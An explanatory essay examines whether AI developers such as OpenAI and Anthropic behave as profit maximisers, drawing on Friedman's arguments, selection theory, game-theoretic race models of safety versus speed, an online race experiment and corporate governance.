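# Do AI developers behave as profit maximisers? Professional norms, routines, reputation and regulation in predictions of their conduct

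## What does it mean to treat an AI developer as a profit maximiser?

An AI developer, also called an AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and a few other large technology companies train models of the same class. Estimating the danger from these models requires assumptions about the companies too, because they decide how much to test a model, when to start selling it and whether to keep earlier promises. A common assumption, taken from economics, is that a developer will do whatever makes it the most money. Critics reply that engineers have professional standards, that large organisations act out of habit, and that customers and governments can punish recklessness. People mean quite different things by the assumption, so it needs a clear definition before anyone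 can weigh those replies.

### Where the assumption enters a safety analysis

A safety analysis is any argument or model that estimates the risk from AI systems and depends on how developers act. Their spending on safety is one example. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week that July, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). An analyst who wants to know how carefully anyone will test the models of 2028 has to project that share forward. A profit-seeking company will keep paying for safety work if it attracts customers, and will otherwise trim it when chips run short. Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety had to compete with computing power and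 expensive staff for limited funds.

Predicting release decisions also requires an assumption about the developer's goals. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This seems to contradict the assumption that OpenAI releases whatever will sell, but a delay can also be the profitable choice if the model would have embarrassed its maker. Outsiders cannot settle such cases with a mechanical rule, since the decisions can depend on judgement. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

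Financial pressure could also lead a developer to abandon its stated intentions. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described advertising in ChatGPT as a last resort. In January 2026, after burning through about $8 billion of cash in a year, the company turned to advertising. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, read the change as a sign of financial pressure. Advertising has little bearing on safety, and "last resort" was not quite a promise. But many safety analyses rely on statements of intent that financial pressure could weaken in the same way. The main ones are safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

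### Profit and its near neighbours

Profit maximisation means choosing whatever yields the highest expected value of present and future profits, discounted to today. In symbols, the company picks the course of action that makes

V = E[ π₀ + π₁/(1+r) + π₂/(1+r)² + … ]

as large as possible, where π₀ is this year's profit, π₁ next year's and so on, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the company marks down money that arrives later. Economists call a formula of this kind, the thing a modelled decision-maker tries to maximise, an objective function.

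Maximising profit is different from maximising revenue or growth. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to about $4.6 billion, while its operating loss widened from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A profit maximiser sells below cost only while it expects to earn the money back, whereas a company that cared only about revenue would do so indefinitely. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* pointed out that OpenAI could cut its losses by raising prices or curbing access, but would risk slower growth. A profit maximiser would at some point accept slower growth to cut its losses, which a company that cared only about growth would never do.

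The share price is harder to separate from profit, because in theory it already equals the discounted value of future profits. Reported profit can still move the opposite way. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi used the prospectus to trace about $72 billion of that loss to accounting charges, mostly on notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders. Operating cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The two goals also differ when investors misjudge a company, since managers who serve the share price will then do what impresses investors, whether or not it ever makes money.

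A developer may also want power, meaning a say in how the technology turns out, and may give up profit to get it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a share structure that lets Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company goes public. Founders who cared only about the price of their shares would keep that control only if they thought it didn't lower the price.

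These distinctions lead to different predictions. Suppose a developer is considering delaying a release by three months. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, so a manager who maximises this year's revenue won't wait. One who maximises profit will wait if an accident would cost more than the lost sales. One who wants power might skip the public release and use the model in-house to build its successor.

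### The horizon problem

Most fast-growing young companies lose money, which is consistent with profit maximisation because the profits can come later. An observer therefore can't tell from this year's accounts whether a company is maximising profit. Even a single finished product is hard to assess. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI made a gross margin of about 30% on running GPT-5, counting only the cost of computing, and roughly broke even after salaries, marketing and other operating costs. These figures exclude the cost of developing the model.

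Opinions differ even more about the more distant future. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* said that the leading labs might never be profitable, and predicted that they would collapse if markets stopped expecting a growing return. Collapse looks less imminent for Anthropic, which by thezvi's count still has about $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But thezvi also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which only very large future revenues could cover.

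A profit-maximising developer's choices therefore depend on how far ahead it looks and how steeply it discounts future profits. Suppose that delaying a release for more testing costs a developer $1 billion now and averts an accident with an expected cost to the company of $3 billion in ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, averting that loss is worth $1.84 billion today, so the developer delays, but at 15% it is worth only $0.74 billion, so the developer releases. The decision changes at a rate of about 11.6%. If the managers look only five years ahead, they ignore the accident and release at any discount rate.

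An analyst who chooses the discount rate and the horizon after seeing the decision can explain any outcome. If the developer waited, it was a patient profit maximiser, and if it released, an impatient one. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, the analyst has to fix both numbers beforehand, from evidence other than the decision in question. Bond markets are a starting point for the rate, and thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt trades at a yield of around 8.5%. Shareholders bear more risk than lenders and want a higher return for it, so the right rate is probably higher. The developer in the example would wait at 8.5% but release at the 15% that a venture investor might ask, so outside evidence can narrow the range of rates and still leave the prediction open.

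### What Friedman defended in 1953 and what he urged in 1970

The assumption can be useful even if nobody at OpenAI is greedy or does sums like these. In the classic argument for this, the economist Milton Friedman (1953) held that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave *as if* they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information they needed to do so. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who says he just figures out his shots. The equations of motion still predict those shots, because he plays as if he had solved them. An as-if model is one that people judge by its predictions, whether or not anyone reasons in the way it describes.

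Statements of motive are therefore weak evidence for or against the profit assumption. Friedman wrote that asking businessmen to explain their decisions tests the theory about as well as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. For AI developers, this applies to a chief executive's essays on safety as much as to a founder's private remarks about getting rich.

Friedman argued that firms can act like profit maximisers without trying to, mainly because of selection. Firms that happen to act profitably prosper and expand, while the others lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. For much of the AI industry's history, investors have kept loss-making developers alive because they expected profits later. Selection has therefore favoured the companies that persuaded investors, which may or may not be the ones that turn out to be profitable.

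Friedman was also more careful about scope than people who borrow his argument tend to be. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The formula does not specify where it works, so people have to learn this by experiment, and Friedman counted the list of cases where a formula works as part of the theory. For ordinary firms, he could cite a long record of applications that evidence had failed to contradict. AI developers are few and young, and that record applies to them only if they resemble ordinary firms in the respects that matter.

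In his more famous essay, *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that executives *ought* to run a company as its owners wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible. He argued that an executive who spends company funds on social causes is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff without having been elected. A person can accept the 1953 claim and reject this one, by thinking that firms do chase profit but shouldn't, or accept this one and reject the 1953 claim. The 1970 essay would have little point if executives were never tempted to pursue other aims, though Friedman doubted that shareholders would let them.

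People often quote Friedman's 1970 doctrine without its limits. Elrick and Thies observe that the headline wording, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, occurs only once in his writings. His full sentence confines profit-seeking to "the rules of the game". Elsewhere in the essay he says these rules are both law and "ethical custom", which leaves room for professional standards. He also accepts that owners may want something other than money, and gives a hospital and a school as examples. If the owners of an AI developer really want to serve a mission, then under the doctrine the managers should serve it.

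Friedman thought that much of what companies called social responsibility was disguised self-interest. For example, a large employer in a small town pays for amenities because they help it recruit. He was probably right about many such cases, but the horizon problem arises here too, because almost any good deed might be profitable over a long enough period.

### Are AI companies ordinary companies?

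In the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (April 2026), Robert Armstrong argued that AI companies will maximise returns to shareholders up to the limits of the law, and that when profit conflicts with a company's internal principles, "profit will win every time". AI companies need so much capital, he argued, that executives who are too cautious for investors will lose their jobs. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single round, from investors who expect a high return and know that the industry will soon need more. Armstrong did not doubt that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sincerely wants to avoid AI's dangers, but he thought this made no difference.

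Three months earlier, The Economist's *Don't be fooled. AI bosses are regular capitalists* (2026) had reached the same conclusion but was more critical of the people involved. It gave four reasons. First, the bosses are self-interested, as when Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked himself in a 2017 diary what would take him to a billion dollars. Second, competition reduces vague commitments to mere show. Third, investors want returns and will press harder for them once the companies go public. Fourth, the corporate enthusiasm for environmental and social causes that peaked in the early 2020s mostly faded when the political climate changed.

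The argument from capital is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on what anyone privately wants. Armstrong's version needs some adjustment for Anthropic, where investors cannot simply vote out founders who hold a majority, but can influence the company by deciding whether to fund its next round. The argument from the diary is the weakest, for the reason Friedman gives: the diary records a wish for a billion dollars, and many people with that wish also do things other than pursue it.

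AI developers do not describe themselves as profit maximisers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its charter, a statement of principles, it says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also pledges to join forces with a rival that seems likely to reach artificial general intelligence first, meaning AI that beats people at most economically valuable work. When it took in investors, it capped the earliest ones' returns at 100 times their stake. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales said that such a cap was almost no limit at all, and the lawyer Rose Chan Loui could find few serious penalties for directors who neglected the mission. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and with the interests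 of people it affects. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the official versions year by year and found that the mention of safety had been removed by then, though a company can add or delete such wording at no expense.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, told investors in October 2026 that it takes a different approach from a typical company. In its prospectus, it mentions its "Company Purpose", the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and adds that it can't promise to achieve it. A prospectus is poor evidence of whether a company maximises profit. Its readers are deciding whether to buy shares, and thezvi suspects Anthropic of playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal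 business.

Amodei has also argued that Anthropic's mission and its pursuit of profit conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his remarks to Fortune that building safe AI brought the company commercial success because businesses want models they can understand and control. If he is right, a developer would act the same way for either motive much of the time, and observers could not tell from its conduct which motive was decisive. They could learn more from cases in which caution costs money and wins no customers.

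### Kovarik's two options

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik (2025) imagines a company with exactly two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 90% chance that nothing happens. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. Option A roughly represents racing ahead and option B going slowly, although Kovarik gives A no upside of its own and assumes that everybody knows the odds.

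Suppose the company is worth V and a fifth of the market is worth a fifth of V. Option A has a one in ten chance of wiping out the whole value, an expected loss of 0.10V. Option B loses 0.20V. A company that counts only its own value picks A, and would keep picking it as long as the chance of destruction was below 20%. This calculation treats the end of the world like any other bankruptcy, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. The same applies to investors, and thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically.

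The calculation leaves out an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the firm and its customers. If H is the harm to everyone else, option A has an expected loss of 0.10(V + H), while B still loses 0.20V. A is better only if H is smaller than V, meaning that everyone and everything else in the world is worth less than one company. This comparison still favours A too much, because the market share lost under B goes to rivals and is mostly not a loss to society.

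A factory that fouls a river poses the same problem on a small scale, and the usual remedy is to make the factory pay. Armstrong wants something similar for AI, mainly through legal liability. But a company can lose no more than its value, V. If a company worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, it can lose only $1 trillion, and other people bear the rest. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident might cause damages too large for it to insure. Like other warnings in a prospectus, this one concerns what shareholders could lose. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

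Kovarik doesn't claim that real companies choose this way. Kovarik deliberately lumps profit, revenue, shareholder value and influence together, and grants that a wish to do good or to follow the stated mission pushes in the other direction. The post then describes ways a company could end up with A even if every employee preferred B.

Four influences might change the choice. A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of an occupation expect of one another, independently of their employer's orders, and it could lead engineers to refuse to work on A. An organisational routine is a procedure that an organisation repeats without deciding afresh each time, so if a release checklist rules out A, nobody compares 0.10V with 0.20V. Reputation is what customers, recruits and officials believe about a company from its past conduct, and it makes A less profitable if they learn of the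 gamble. Regulation can forbid A or penalise it, but the penalty has to apply to taking the risk, because a fine imposed after the disaster would fall on a company already worth nothing. Reputation and regulation both work by changing V, so even a pure profit maximiser responds to them. Norms and routines can stop a developer from choosing A even when A is more profitable, and in those cases the profit assumption gives the wrong prediction.

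## Does competition make developers behave alike whatever their motives?

If a developer's engineers refuse to take a profitable risk, its rivals might still take it. They could then drive the developer out of business, leaving only risk-takers, or it could lower its standards to keep up and act as they do. Either way, an outsider could predict the industry's conduct without knowing anyone's motives. Economists have worked out both mechanisms, but AI companies only partly meet the conditions for them.

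### Survival of the profitable

In a 1950 paper, the economist Armen Alchian anticipated Friedman's claim that selection makes firms act like profit maximisers. Alchian argued that realised profits determine which firms survive, whether those profits came from reasoning or luck. "Those who suffer losses disappear", he wrote in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). He imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where cars will still be moving the next day, even though none of the drivers planned their route.

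To pass Alchian's test, a firm needs to make a positive profit, not the highest possible one. A company that could earn $10 billion a year but spends $3 billion of it on caution still passes. It would fail only if competition had pushed the best attainable profit below $3 billion. A developer with a large market share and few rivals usually faces much less competition than that.

Sidney Winter, and later Richard Nelson and Winter in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), replied that selection requires conditions Alchian had not supplied. A firm that finds a profitable practice by chance has to keep it up, and Nelson and Winter explained this persistence by organisational routines. The practice then has to spread, either because the firm grows at the expense of others or because they copy it, and copying is hard if nobody at the successful firm knows why it succeeded. The market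 also has to stay similar for long enough, since a practice that was profitable last year may lose money this year. Even when these conditions hold, selection can only favour the best of the practices that firms have tried.

AI development is unlikely to meet these conditions. Patient investors have shielded OpenAI and Anthropic from Alchian's test, and Google can pay for its models out of its other businesses. There are also very few developers. Hundreds of restaurants close in a big city every year, so the habits of the survivors are some evidence of what is profitable, but if one AI company out of five failed, it could be bad luck.

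Selection is particularly unreliable when disasters are rare. Suppose a reckless developer saves money by skipping tests and runs a 2% chance each year of a ruinous accident. It has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident for five years, and by then it will probably have outgrown a more careful rival, even if skipping the tests was a bad bet for its shareholders. Selection would then have favoured recklessness rather than the highest expected profit.

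### The first race model

Competition can also change which choice is best for a developer that is in no danger of closing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reasoned that a company certain to be first would invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators reward it. A company with rivals gains more from moving fast. If it cuts safety to do so, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to make cuts too. Other industries where speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, mostly avoid this race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make those firms pay for their safety failures.

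Race models are game-theoretic versions of this argument, in which developers trade safety against speed to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds.

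Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers s by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the gain is δse/μ. The team has also added δ to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/n of cases in which it wins, so the cost is δ/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone.

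When two teams know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes more risk when the gap is small. If they know nothing about capabilities but enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety. Motives therefore matter a great deal in this model. However, Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so the model cannot show what happens to a well-meaning team among hostile ones.

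### Why everyone matches the most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models N players who differ in how much they want to win. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, a number x between 0 and some maximum. A looser technology is stronger, but if any player crosses a danger threshold, whose position nobody knows, all of them suffer a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the loosest choice any player makes and F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below x.

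If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability xᵢ^α / Σⱼ xⱼ^α. The exponent α measures decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead is worth. A player that is 10% looser than its only rival wins 72% of the time at α = 10 and 99% of the time at α = 50. A catastrophe costs every player 1, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth πᵢ, which can vary from player to player. Player i's objective function is

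Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] · (xᵢ^α / Σⱼ xⱼ^α) · πᵢ − F(x_max).

If a player is stricter than its loosest rival, loosening a little makes it more likely to win. This adds no risk, because the rival's choice already determines the chance of catastrophe. The player therefore keeps loosening until it matches that rival. In any equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they must all have chosen the same x.

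Once the players are level, any player that goes further adds risk. They all fear the catastrophe equally, but the player with the highest π values a better chance at the prize most, so it is the first to want to go further. If it prefers to stay put, so do the others; otherwise it moves and they follow. The common level therefore depends only on the most reckless player's π, written as π from here on.

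To find the level, suppose this player loosens by 1%. Its chance of winning, if everyone survives, rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π/100. Meanwhile the chance of survival falls by ε per cent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. Losing the chance to survive costs the player 1 + π/N, the catastrophe itself plus its expected share of the prize. The player therefore stays put only if

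[(N − 1)/N²] · [π/(1 + π/N)] · α ≤ ε.

With two players and a prize worth 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × (0.1/1.05) × 10 = 0.238 at α = 10, and 1.19 at α = 50. Converting these values into probabilities requires an assumption about F. In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe, R, rises in proportion to x, which makes ε equal to R/(1 − R). In the safest equilibrium, R is therefore 0.238/1.238, or about 19%, at α = 10, and 1.19/2.19, or about 54%, at α = 50.

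Both players end up much worse off than if they had tied at almost no risk, which would be worth 0.05 to each (half a chance of a prize of 0.1). In equilibrium they get −0.15 at α = 10 and −0.52 at α = 50. They could do worse still, because dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too. If only one player keeps any restrictions, that player gives up the contest without making anyone safer. Polborn sets that outcome aside, reasoning that players would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium.

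### Which assumptions make motives irrelevant?

In Polborn's result, only the most eager player's motives affect the outcome. If the less eager of the two players valued the prize at 0.01 instead of 0.1, nothing would change. If both valued it at 0.01, the chance of catastrophe at α = 10 would fall from 19% to 2.4%. On this model, an analyst predicting the industry's conduct should study its most reckless member and ignore the average.

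That member need not be the greediest, because the prize π covers anything a player likes about winning, including the belief that the world will be better off if the right people win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, suggests treating the people racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as rational actors who believe that the winner will decide the fate of humanity. Someone who believes that could have a very high π and no interest in money.

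The argument assumes that every player wants to win at least a little. Polborn mentions Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humankind. A player with that attitude places no value on the prize (π = 0), so it gains nothing by catching up and may as well stay strict. Suppose it holds at a level that carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, while its rival values the prize at 0.1 and α is 10. By Polborn's formula, the rival does best by going only slightly further, to about 1.5%, because that already wins the contest 98% of the time. When both players wanted to win, the chance of catastrophe was 19%. A developer that truly didn't mind losing could therefore make the race far safer by staying strict and letting its rival win, but with any positive π, however small, it would go back to matching its rival.

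This sudden jump suggests that the result depends heavily on the model's details. Most importantly, the model assumes that only the loosest player determines the risk. If two careless developers were more dangerous than one, a cautious developer would add to the danger by matching the loosest player, so it might stop short of that. The main version of the model also treats loosening as free. Polborn notes that players who cared much less about winning might stay behind if they had to pay for a stronger technology. Developers do pay for chips and salaries, so some differences in motive should affect their conduct.

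Decisiveness also matters but is hard to measure. Askell and colleagues pointed out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries do better than the first company to enter. If the same is true of AI, α is low and developers have little reason to race.

### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

In Polborn's model, the danger is greatest with two competitors, provided that no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes the opposite, that more firms mean more danger.

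In the 2026 model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, a larger part goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

The expected payoff to firms from reaching AGI also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

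An invented example shows how this can happen. Five firms with equal chances of winning race for a prize worth 100, with a 20% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe costing each firm 200. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −24. If one firm drops out and the other four continue with an 18% chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff is −0.18 × 200 = −36, so it stays in. All five would prefer that nobody raced, which would give each a payoff of 0. With only two firms and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected payoff would be 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = +25, so each firm would expect to gain from racing.

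*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision. It cancels completely only if a rival's withdrawal leaves the risk unchanged. In the example, a firm would do better to leave if leaving cut the chance of catastrophe below 12%. A market leader's departure might do that, but a minor competitor's probably wouldn't.

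The following table shows how strongly the effect of extra competitors depends on the model. The middle column uses Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams ignorant of capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. The right column uses Polborn's worked example, with π = 0.1 and α = 10.

| Number of developers | Chance of disaster if only the winner's safety counts | Chance of disaster if the loosest developer's choice counts |
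|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 80% | 14% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% |

In the model where only the winner's safety matters, a careless team endangers itself only if it wins. With ten teams, it bears the extra risk it creates one time in ten, so it has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a careless player can set off the catastrophe without winning, so it bears all the extra risk it creates, however many rivals it has. Extra rivals also make a small lead less likely to decide the contest. The 2026 model makes resources scarce, so a firm that puts more into speed has less left for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint weakens a player somewhat but uses up no resources.

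Real AI development has some features of each model. A trailing developer's model can do serious harm, as Polborn assumed. Chips and skilled staff are scarce, as in the 2026 model, although the industry's total supply is growing. An analyst therefore can't say with much confidence whether a sixth developer would make things better or worse. In each model, though, two competitors are more dangerous than one developer alone.

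All of them also treat safety as something that slows a developer down, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Fierce competition should then increase spending on preventing the many types of accident that would annoy customers. Developers neglect research into catastrophes that have not happened yet, and the paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If this is right, competition makes developers behave alike, in that they all work to prevent the failures customers notice and are careless about the rest.

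### What people did in an experimental race

The players in these models calculate their best move, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a simple race played by volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each volunteer played a company with one competitor. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further at the end won a £2 prize, which was split equally in a tie.

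A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked losing all its own earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. But participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and the gambling task did not predict their choices. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing earlier results, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

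These results fit poorly with the expectation that people maximise their earnings. The researchers analysed four simple strategies, which were always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. If players used only these strategies and cared only about expected earnings, they would play Unsafe throughout at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, and Safe throughout at 90%. Actual behaviour hardly changed with the risk. The comparison is rough, since other strategies can earn more. For example, a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win outright by choosing Unsafe once.

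Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so. The association was weaker (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being less safe throughout, so those differences may explain part of it.

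The evidence linking falling behind to unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for first-round choices, p rises to 0.113, and in a simpler regression the estimate has the opposite sign. The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one.

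The participants had an average age of 28.5, 44% were South African, and they earned £2 plus a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. An AI developer, by contrast, can spend months on a decision and take advice from lawyers, safety researchers and a board. An even bigger difference is that reckless winners in the experiment harmed only themselves, while much of the harm from a reckless developer would fall on other people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much risk a company would accept. Its finding about imitation applies more readily to companies, because they can also see a rival's last move, and some developers' safety policies explicitly let them respond to what competitors do. A forecast of one developer's conduct should probably take into account what its rivals have just done.

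### Why a self-interested developer might want common rules

Polborn's two players are both worse off if they race, so each would accept a rule that held both to a stricter standard, even if neither cared about anyone else. Their chances of winning would remain equal and the danger would fall. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita likewise concludes that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the model he built with Dziuda and Polborn, one firm can also gain by committing itself to go slowly, if rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response.

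Firms might instead agree to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the Armstrong model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then hurts less, so firms take fewer risks. For two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster without a pledge is 83% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.083. If both promise half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as money they keep, the chance of disaster falls to 73% and the payoff rises to 0.147. Bova and colleagues found that the benefit of joining was greatest when the race was most dangerous. But the pledge works only if firms value the donations. If they don't, by the same formulas the chance of disaster stays at 83% and the payoff halves, so a pure profit maximiser would refuse to sign.

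Developers that want a common rule may still find it hard to keep. Askell and colleagues listed five things that help: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models restraint between states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to find out. Detection also becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because little time remains to punish cheating. Companies that made a private agreement would face the same difficulty.

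In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole field. By September, OpenAI was publicly calling for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In an essay that month, Amodei called for slower progress, common safety standards and outside evaluators with employee-like access. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Yet in early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched new products within two days of one another. Martin thought that the companies' competing incentives could make a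 slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

The race models predict that developers will ask for a joint slowdown while continuing to compete, and doing so is neither hypocritical nor proof of good intentions. A developer that cared only about profit could behave this way, and so could one that cared mainly about humanity but thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Critics called the informal agreement a cartel, since companies that slow down together can also avoid the cost of competing. A company's position on the details of a proposed rule is better evidence of its motives than its general support for rules. A profit maximiser will back a limit that restricts its rivals at least as much as itself, and will resist one that would take away its lead.

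## Do ownership and legal form change what a developer aims at?

A developer facing competition can still give up some profit for other aims, especially when it has few rivals. Whether it does so depends partly on who controls it and what the law lets them do. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures meant to protect their missions from investors, while Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional company. If these structures work, an analyst can't assume that all three pursue profit to the same degree.

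### What an ordinary board may already do

Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors more freedom than people often assume. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays a model for three months can explain that an accident would have damaged the company's reputation, and no court will check whether the delay was more profitable than an earlier release. Directors can defend many decisions as profitable in the long run, which protects them in court and also makes profit maximisation hard to test.

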